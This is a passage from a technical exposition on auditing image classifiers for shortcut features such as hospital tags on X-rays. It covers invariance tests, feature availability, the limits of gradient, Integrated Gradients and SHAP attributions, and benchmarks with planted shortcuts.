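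The right test also depends on the source of the association. If the association is purely spurious and comes from how somebody selected reviews for the data set, the right test for the reviews is again the one within levels of the label. An auditor who picks the wrong test can therefore wrongly conclude that a model relies on the shortcut. For example, Model A's raw difference of 0.64 would fail the unconditional test, which is the wrong one for X-rays.

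In the 1,000-image example, A fails even the conditional test, which amounts to comparing error rates between conflicting and other cases. The specialist hospital attracts patients with more visible opacity, so opacity and the tag remain associated among patients with the same diagnosis. The causal diagram behind the test omits this link, so a failure means that the model is not invariant or that the diagram is wrong.

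Passing is even less conclusive. A model might predict disease when an image either has a tag or comes from a portable machine, but not both. If every hospital uses portable machines for half its images, regardless of the diagnosis, the model predicts disease for half the tagged images and half the untagged ones, among sick and healthy patients alike. It passes both tests, yet adding or removing the tag reverses every prediction. Ignorability and overlap hold here too, and the true average effect is zero. The auditor would find the reliance only by comparing images from the same type of machine.

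Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that independence conditions alone, however many a model satisfies, put no bound on the share of cases that a feature leaves unaffected. They take a binary feature and a binary outcome, and sort cases into four types by outcome: always 0, always 1, the same as the feature, and the opposite of the feature. If the outcome is independent of the feature, the last two types must be equally common, but the data do not show how common they are. When the outcome is 1 half the time, the share of unaffected cases can be anything from 0 to 100%. The range narrows when one outcome is more common than the other. By their formula, if a model predicts disease in only 10% of cases with and without the tag, the tag must leave at least 80% of its predictions unaffected, because disease predictions are so rare.

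They also prove that, among discrete causal models that pass the tests, the exactly invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never be exactly invariant. This matters less for an audit, because trained models are not picked at random and an auditor would usually accept a nearly invariant model. The missing bound is more serious because, without it, passing the tests does not establish near-invariance either.

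### Ease of extraction

When the tag and the opacity always agree, the training data favour neither A nor B, but training still produces a model. Hermann and colleagues tested whether models use whichever feature predicts the label better. They varied how reliably a feature predicts the label, which they call predictivity, separately from how easy it is to extract, which they call availability.

The researchers generated data from two hidden features, each of which pointed to one of two classes, and embedded them in inputs of 100 numbers. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was right at most that often, but they made it more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. After training, they tested each network on 900 points spread evenly over all combinations of the two features, which ensured overlap. They then measured how much more closely the network's decisions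 followed the shortcut than the core feature. From this they subtracted the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier, because it also makes some use of a shortcut that carries information.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification of the shortcut, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks had relatively little of it, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it. The bias also appeared with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where availability meant size. ResNet-18, an image classifier, relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive.

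A theoretical analysis of wide two-layer networks helps to explain this by comparing how sensitive the learned function is to each feature's availability. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, the difference between them has the same sign as a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂², where a is a feature's availability and μ increases with its predictivity. High availability can therefore make up for low predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the network always favours the more available one. The derivation relies on approximations, including a small spread in the data, but its results agree with the experiments.

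The researchers also trained ResNet-18 on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy fell on images whose background contradicted the bird, by far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on these images.

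If the tag is large and crisp and the opacity is faint, an auditor with identical records from A and B therefore has some reason to suspect B. This suspicion comes from experience with how networks train, but the record alone is consistent with any effect from 0 to 0.8, even assuming that neither feature lowers the score. An auditor also cannot dismiss a shortcut just because it predicts the label less well than the core feature.

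## What feature attribution can identify

When the tag and the opacity agree in every recorded image, models A and B leave identical records. An auditor who can run the models or read their gradients has more evidence. Many auditors start with feature attribution, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Laid over an X-ray, the scores form a heat map. Inferring from a high score on the tag that the model relies on it, or from a low score that it does not, requires assumptions about the model that cannot be established from the scores.

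### How the scores arise

The gradient is the simplest attribution. It requires only the model and one input, and gives the rate at which the output changes as each input entry alone increases. These rates describe the model's behavior only near that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although lowering x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

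Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, also requires a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of whatever is in x. For photographs this is often a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each entry's slope along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

score of entry i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the average.

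Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It takes a model, an input x and a set of reference inputs, usually the training data. For any group J of features, let v(J) be the average output when the features in J keep their values from x and the reference inputs supply the others. Now add the features to J one at a time. The SHAP value of a feature is the change in v when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With only opacity C and tag S, the value for the tag is

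½[v(S) − v(∅)] + ½[v(C, S) − v(C)].

With d features, there are 2ᵈ possible groups, so software approximates the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, fits a weighted regression to a sample of the groups.

The reference inputs can supply the missing features in two ways. Lundberg and Lee define v by a conditional average over reference inputs that match x on the features in J. To make the calculation manageable, they treat the features as independent and draw the missing ones from the whole reference set. Most software uses this second, marginal version.

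The difference matters a great deal for an audit. Suppose an image has both opacity and a tag, and the two always agree in the data. Under the conditional version, v(∅) is 0.5 and v is 0.9 for every other group, so opacity and the tag each get 0.2 for both model A and model B. Under the marginal version, opacity gets 0.4 and the tag gets 0 for model A, and the values are reversed for model B. The marginal version can distinguish the models because it runs them on images with only one of the two features, which the file of past cases does not contain. From here on, SHAP means the marginal version.

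An attribution score can correctly show that a model uses a feature even when that feature has no statistical association with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP for giving weight to such features, called "suppressor" variables. Suppose one input is disease plus exposure error, and another is the exposure error alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first to isolate disease, so it relies on exposure error even though exposure error is unrelated to disease. A nonzero score correctly reflects that reliance, but it is not evidence that exposure error predicts disease by itself or is a shortcut.

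### Completeness, linearity and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues found that they could not evaluate attribution methods by experiment. When a score looked wrong, they could not separate a fault in the method from odd behaviour by the model or from the unnatural images that the test had created. They therefore chose a method by the axioms it satisfies. Two such axioms matter here, in the form that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give them:

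- Completeness: the scores of all features add up to f(x) − E f(X), the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The baseline may be one input or a whole distribution.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model.

SHAP satisfies both axioms, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. The gradient is not complete because its slopes do not add up to a difference in output. When the model is a sum of single-feature functions, the two axioms together require feature j's attribution to be fⱼ(xⱼ) − E fⱼ(Xⱼ).

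The argument for completeness is that it gives the scores units. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that it gives meaning to their size and sign. For example, if a model sets insurance premiums, a complete attribution splits the premium into amounts that add up. But when features interact, completeness fixes only the total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley rule behind SHAP assigns ½ to each. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

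The scores also depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies by a pixel's distance from its baseline value, so a pixel at that value scores zero however the model uses it. With a black baseline, every pixel of a black tag scores zero. SHAP has a similar limitation. For a linear model, as Lundberg and Lee note, the score is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, so a patient of average age gets a score of zero for age even if the model relies heavily on age. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, lists the baseline and the treatment of correlated features among the things researchers should report.

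For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares baselines by their distance from the true counterfactual, the image as it would look without the finding. If the model's gradients are bounded and do not change too fast, a closer baseline gives a tighter bound on the error of Integrated Gradients.

Now suppose the baseline is the same X-ray with only the tag removed. By completeness, the scores add up to the change in output from removing the tag, which is exactly the model's reliance on it for that image. This is the most favourable case for attribution, but the auditor could get the same number by running the model on both images and subtracting the outputs.

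### A positive slope and a negative score

Attribution scores can mislead when the baseline differs from the change the auditor has in mind. Suppose a model has one feature, f(x) = x² − x, and the auditor examines it at x = 1. The slope there is 2x − 1 = +1, so a small increase in x raises the output. Let the baseline have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, for example with values of about 0.775 and −0.775 equally often. The average output over the baseline is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and the output at x = 1 is 0. Because the model has only one feature, any complete method must give that feature a score of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

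The score is correct in that the output at x = 1 is 0.6 below the baseline average, but increasing x raises the output rather than lowering it. The sign of the score also depends on the baseline. For the same model at the same point, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 0, and a baseline of 0.5 gives +0.25.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often the score and the slope have opposite signs in a small family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. They state that this happens for at least a quarter of the models if the baseline average of Xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. The result also requires the baseline's mean to be zero, which the proof in their appendix assumes but their statement omits. With n = 2, mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, about 30% of the time. If the baseline is instead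 the single point 0.8, whose square of 0.64 meets the stated condition, they differ only when a lies between 0.50 and 0.56, about 2% of the time.

### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers far richer models. They treat the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test about one feature of one input. The null hypothesis is that the model's output follows some curve g₀ as the feature varies within a distance δ of its current value, and the alternative is that the output follows another curve, g₁. To test for a shortcut, an auditor could choose a flat g₀ and a rising g₁.

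The auditor sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood. A black image usually meets this condition, and so does a training set with even one suitable example farther than δ away.
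- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Networks built from ReLU units can represent such functions if they are reasonably large.

For every complete and linear method, it then follows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

An auditor who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. These sum to 1, and no rule for reading the attribution scores can guarantee a higher sum.

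Even an auditor who knows the attribution exactly cannot use it to tell apart any two local behaviours that the model class allows. Because this is a failure of identification, approximating the SHAP values more accurately would not help.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere so that the attribution takes any chosen value. For example, suppose the feature is the brightness of a tag, with a present value of 0.8, a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.1. Each of the three models depends only on brightness, and its output follows straight lines between the points below.

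| Behaviour near 0.8 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Falling | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three models have the same attribution because it depends only on the outputs at 0 and 0.8. The attribution can also change while the behaviour near 0.8 stays the same. The flat model's attribution would be 0 if its output at 0 were 0.5, and −0.4 if that output were 0.9.

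The general proof works the same way. Outside the neighbourhood, the model follows a line. Part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, so changing the line's slope changes the model's average output over the baseline, and we can choose a slope that produces any attribution we want. Bilodeau and colleagues build one model that follows g₀ inside the neighbourhood and another that follows g₁ there, both with an attribution of zero. If a test rejects the null hypothesis with probability h when the attribution is zero, it does so for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h.

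The 0.3 in the table is meaningful despite the theorem, because turning the tag from black to its present brightness raises the output by 0.3 in all three models. But the auditor cannot infer the effect of a smaller change. The theorem stops applying once the neighbourhood is wide enough to contain the whole baseline.

It also does not directly cover a tag that is simply present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for continuous features and expect it to extend to discrete ones with more than a few values. Yet SHAP can miss a binary tag too. Suppose that half the images have opacity and half have a tag, and that a model gives these scores:

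- opacity and tag: 0.9
- opacity, no tag: 0.7
- tag, no opacity: 0.1
- neither: 0.7

Removing the tag from an image with both features lowers its score by 0.2, but the tag's SHAP value for that image is zero. With v(∅) = 0.6, v(S) = 0.5, v(C) = 0.8 and v(C, S) = 0.9, the SHAP value is ½(−0.1) + ½(0.1) = 0. The tag raises scores when there is opacity and lowers them by more when there is none, and these effects cancel in the average over the two orders of adding the features. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for inferring from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival.

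### Does the worst case matter for trained networks?

Attributions may be more reliable in practice than the theorem suggests, because the theorem covers the least favourable function in a rich class, and an audited model need not be that function. Training on real data may favour networks that behave similarly near an input and farther from it. The functions in the proof are not exotic and need only a few bends, but we cannot infer from this how often training produces them.

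Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image sets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each set, they trained ten networks from different random starts and took 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, using 20 altered copies, and recorded the output. This gave them true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature raises the output on average, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases.

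SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with a baseline of minimum values, but it was often near chance with either.

On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input). They also failed in many cases, and it was impossible to tell from the scores which ones. On the images, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the slope at an input still approximated the model well farther from that input.

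These experiments answer the objection for questions about moderate changes to single features. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts in images, because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel. Changing one pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects most classifiers, whereas a hospital tag covers many pixels that change together. Tests with planted artifacts are closer to that case.

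More recent evidence on trained networks is mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for features inside a language model with the effect of switching each feature off, in 100 sentences. The features were extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many parts, few of them active at once. Scores calculated for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effect better than scores averaged over sentences. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but this advantage vanished when only features active in the sentence were compared, and an auditor can see which features are active without attribution. The result on direction is evidence for SHAP, though switching a feature off resembles a comparison with a baseline, so the test suits a complete method better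 than a test of small changes would.

*Signal or noise?* reports that attribution maps for electrocardiogram classifiers agreed only moderately when the networks differed in their random seed. The average correlation was 0.52, and it was 0.57 for detecting normal heart rhythm, a simple task. These correlations cannot show whether the maps differ because the attribution methods are noisy or because the networks rely on different parts of the signal. The paper treats the disagreement as a failure of consistency, citing the axiom that networks with the same input-output function should get the same attributions, but equally accurate networks can compute different functions.

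*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good retrained models may use the features differently. This matters to a scientist who wants to learn about the disease, but an auditor of one deployed model does not need a ranking that also holds for retrained versions.

### Restrictions that make attributions informative

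The impossibility theorem does not apply to linear models because their behaviour far from an input determines their behaviour nearby. For each feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both return the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, so an auditor can divide by that difference to recover the weight. The score alone does not give even the sign of the weight, since a feature with a positive weight and a value below its baseline gets a negative score. The weight cannot be recovered when the feature equals its baseline, because the difference is zero.

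For nonlinear models, the gradient identifies the effect of a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient can distinguish sensitive from insensitive models perfectly at a small enough radius, where complete and linear methods still fail. But in their proof the radius depends on the model, so to choose one in advance, an auditor needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and changes by at most 2 for each unit that the feature moves. Raising the feature by 0.1 then changes the output by 0.05, give or take 0.01. Raising it by 1 changes the output by 0.5, give or take 1, so the auditor can't tell whether the output rises or falls.

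Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a matching conclusion with a different argument. They start with all functions that the auditor considers possible and that agree with the model's prediction at x. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the predictions these functions could make on a random sample of other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny wiggle near x can give it any slope there without affecting its predictions on the sample. Limiting the slope alone does not make gradients informative, but also limiting how fast the slope changes does.

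Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth has a known limit. For unlimited trees, the scores remain uninformative even when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, the setting in which SHAP seems most natural. Collecting SHAP values or gradients at more inputs does not help either, as long as the number of inputs is finite. An explanation counts as informative here if it lets an auditor rule out anything at all with certainty. This standard is lenient about how much must be ruled out but strict about certainty, since an auditor might accept high probability. Günther and colleagues still consider uninformative explanations useful for debugging and exploration, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm.

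*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) provides a way to draw a sound conclusion from many SHAP values. Practitioners often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a data set and drop features with a small average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a model that uses a feature even though its SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. SHAP values depend partly on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur, and these outputs can hide the model's dependence on the feature.

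They propose shuffling each column of the data separately, so that every value of one feature can appear with every value of the others. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at all such combinations, the model does not use the feature on any of them. This test would detect the binary tag that scored zero above, because its value is −0.2 on images with a tag and no opacity. Taking absolute values before averaging also matters, because positive and negative values can cancel. In the previous section's model, which predicts disease for images with a tag or a portable machine but not both, the tag's average effect is zero. Yet if each feature occurs independently in half the images, the tag's SHAP value is 0.25 or −0.25 on every image.

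When the average absolute value is small but not zero, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the average is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model below d²ε, where d is the number of features. With 10 features and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.01, a typical difference of at most 0.1. With 1,000 features and the same ε, the bound is 100, which is too large to be informative for outputs between 0 and 1. The bound is also an average over shuffled inputs, so the difference could be larger on real inputs if they are rare among the shuffled combinations. A similar theorem covers KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error.

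Another response is to give up the axioms. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a language model's internal components so that the top-ranked ones preserve a chosen behaviour when the rest take their values from a different input. They point out that the theorem does not apply, because adding the same number to every score does not change their ranking, which therefore need not satisfy completeness. More importantly, they optimise the task of interest directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. Avoiding the theorem does not by itself establish identification, however, and their ranking depends on which pairs of inputs they choose.

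### Asking the model directly

The most direct way to learn how an output responds to a feature is to change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version for a model whose output is zero at the starting point. The auditor tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and concludes that the model is sensitive if any output is above zero. If the output really stays at zero, this test never raises a false alarm. If it reaches at least ε somewhere, and cannot change by more than L per unit, the probability of detecting this is at least

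1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The formula holds because outputs near the peak must also be above zero. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five queries detect the sensitivity with a probability of 92%. The same limit on steepness would not exempt SHAP or Integrated Gradients from the impossibility result, since the proof also works with functions that obey such a limit.

If p features can vary separately, the fraction falls from 0.4 to 0.4ᵖ. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 queries, assuming the peak is not near the edge of the permitted range. If the output is highest when all ten pixels are at their maximum, the range around the peak is half as wide for each pixel, so the fraction falls to 0.2¹⁰ and random search may need more than 22 million queries. This case is plausible because a model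 that relies on a watermark may well respond more strongly to a brighter one.

An auditor who suspects this can try the maximum first. More generally, an auditor who already has a particular watermark in mind can fade the whole watermark in and out instead of searching all combinations of its pixels. This makes the problem one-dimensional again, so a handful of queries per image is enough, provided that the auditor can fade the watermark without altering anything else.

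## Attribution methods tested on planted shortcuts

An auditor usually has nothing to check a real X-ray model's heat map against. If the map highlights the lungs, the model may be using the lungs, or it may be using a hospital tag that the method missed. To learn how often a method misses shortcuts, researchers plant one by adding a mark to the training images of one class, then train a model and check whether the explanations highlight the mark.

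The test works because the researchers have the program that adds the mark. They can run the model on the same image with and without the mark, and the edit matches the training data because the same program produced both. The difference in output is the model's true reliance on the mark. Nobody has such a program for a shortcut that arose by accident, and an auditor who did could measure reliance directly and would hardly need a heat map. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that people use attribution because they cannot anticipate every artifact, so a good test has to resemble that situation.

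### Making sure the model uses the mark

A model may ignore any shortcut in its data, including a planted one. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore judge explanations only against the features that influence the model's prediction. In an example from *AttributionLab* (2023), objects at the centre and at the edge of an image were both meant to matter, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. Zhou and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier test with photographs of dogs and birds, where the background matched the label perfectly. A model trained on these images could also do well from the animal alone, so a heat map that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

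Zhou and colleagues relabel images of birds by coin flip and then add a watermark to those with a positive label. Nothing about the bird now predicts the label, so a model that does clearly better than 50% must be using the watermark. They trained 100 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five manipulations such as a watermark or a blur. For the 70 networks with accuracy above 95%, a correct attribution map should put nearly all its weight inside the region that the manipulation can alter. None of the five attribution methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of its weight there on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

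A correct attribution map can also highlight a place where a watermark is missing. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model may classify an image as negative because there is no watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both places as correct.

Even a well-checked test with planted shortcuts provides little evidence about whether a method can detect unplanted ones unless the two situations are alike. The real shortcut should resemble the planted one in size, visibility and strength, and the auditor should have the same kind of input and prior knowledge that the test assumed. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) considers planting one of the most valid ways to test explanations of text models, but warns that a model may behave very differently on texts with and without the planted correlation.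 Success on texts that contain the correlation therefore shows only that a method can detect a known shortcut.

### Tag, stripe and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed their experiments for the case where an auditor does not know what the shortcut is. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag read "MGH" and appeared on the images of children before puberty.

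To check that a model relied on the mark, they took images without it that the model did not assign to the marked class j, and added it:

spurious score = P(prediction is j with the mark | prediction was not j without it)

A score of 0.9 for the tag means that adding it changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 such X-rays. Models scoring above 0.85 counted as reliant, and those scoring below 0.1 for every mark and every class counted as normal. The results therefore concern only models that rely on a mark heavily or hardly at all. Because the score counts only changes in the predicted class, a "normal" model's output may still change slightly when the tag is added.

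Three measures compare the resulting heat maps:

- **Known-shortcut detection** compares the reliant model's map for a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps of the reliant and the normal model for an unmarked image. A high value is bad, because an auditor who sees only unmarked images would notice nothing unusual.
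- **False alarm** compares the maps of the two models for a marked image. A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks as if it relied on the mark.

All three use structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients and, in brackets, the value for Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

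| Images | Mark | Known-shortcut detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Tag | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) |
| Knee | Tag | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) |
| Dogs | Tag | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
| Hand | Blur | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) |
| Knee | Blur | 0.13–0.18 (0.31) | 0.22–0.27 (0.67) | 0.33–0.38 (0.58) |
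| Dogs | Blur | 0.29–0.31 (0.35) | 0.33–0.38 (0.71) | 0.47–0.56 (0.73) |

The attribution maps highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, and results were similar for the stripes. The maps did not highlight the blur, even though the models relied on it and the researchers knew where to look.

An attribution map that highlights the tag can be weak evidence that the model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the "normal" model's map for a tagged image with the ideal map for a reliant model. For the gradient on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76, higher than the 0.71 for models that did rely on the tag. The difference was clearer on hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.46 for normal models and 0.67 for reliant ones. Part of the overlap may arise because the definition of "normal" allows a slight response to the tag. Even so, an auditor who saw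 the tag highlighted on the dog classifier's map would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. This fits Guided Backpropagation, whose maps for the two models were very similar. For the other methods, the similarity was weak. But two normal networks trained from different random starts would also produce somewhat different maps, and a value of 0.37 means little without knowing how similar those maps would be. In practice, the auditor has only one model and no normal version to compare it with.

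### Concepts, training images and human judges

The study also tested two other types of explanation. One is TCAV, a concept activation method, which starts from images that share a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. It trains a linear classifier to find the concept's direction in the model's activations, then measures how moving in that direction changes the score for a class. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the reliance and was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, but it struggled with the blur. When they tested only the clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no statistically significant difference between reliant and normal models, so an auditor has to think of the tag before TCAV can test it.

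Training-point ranking orders the training images by how much each one influences the model's loss on a given test image. When the test image had the mark, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the model relied on the mark. To find the shortcut this way, an auditor has to choose a marked test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard quality check, which measures the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, could mislead the auditor. This share rose in models that relied on the mark, because the mark and the class went together.

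Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw one type of explanation with the predictions, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts and left the others uninformed. These are the median ratings:

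| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Reliant model, uninformed | Reliant model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the reliant model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for uninformed participants, which is fair if the aim is to stop a bad model. The explanations did have some effect, since uninformed participants who saw one gave the reliant model a 3, against 4 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. But a 3 is noncommittal, and those who saw the training-point ranking also gave the normal model a 3.

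### Why an unmarked image can look normal

An auditor who explains only untagged images can miss a model's reliance on the tag. For example, let C be lung opacity and S the tag, each 0 or 1. A normal model outputs 0.1 + 0.4C, and one that relies on the tag outputs 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.4S. The two outputs are equal on untagged images. If the reference images are also untagged, SHAP gives the tag an attribution of 0 and gives opacity the same attribution in both models, so explaining more untagged images would not distinguish them.

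If half the reference images have the tag, its SHAP value on an untagged image is 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2 for the reliant model and still 0 for the normal one. SHAP can therefore distinguish the two models only if the tag appears in the image or in the reference set. Gradients may also miss the tag, because brightening a single pixel in an empty corner does not create a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to apply attribution methods to inputs that contain the suspected mark, and to compute the attributions for the class associated with that mark. This can support a suspicion about a specific, visible shortcut, preferably with a normal model for comparison, but it is a poor way to rule out shortcuts that nobody has specified.

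### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people miss it. Their measure replaces the human judge with a classifier. For each mark, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models, then used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 is chance.

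This has two advantages over structural similarity, because it puts heat maps, concepts and training-point rankings on the same scale and has a clear zero point. Cardozo and colleagues demonstrated the second advantage with artificial heat maps. Ideal maps scored 1.000 on known-shortcut detection and maps of pure noise scored 0.965, so that measure barely distinguished the two. The new score was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise. The result also casts doubt on the rule of thumb for interpreting similarity values, at least outside the images for which Adebayo and colleagues proposed it.

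They then tested real methods on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the mark. On flat shapes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83, training-point ranking 0.80 to 0.89 and concept extraction 0.71 to 0.74. On three-dimensional shapes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 to 1.00, while the other two methods mostly did worse than on flat shapes. The heat maps scored 0.84 to 0.90 even for unmarked flat shapes of the class that usually had the mark, perhaps because the models responded to its absence.

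The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 labelled models, half of which relied on the mark. An auditor facing an unknown shortcut has no such collection and could not build one without first guessing the shortcut. The score shows that the two groups' explanations differ, which rules out complete observational equivalence, but it does not provide a way to interpret the difference.

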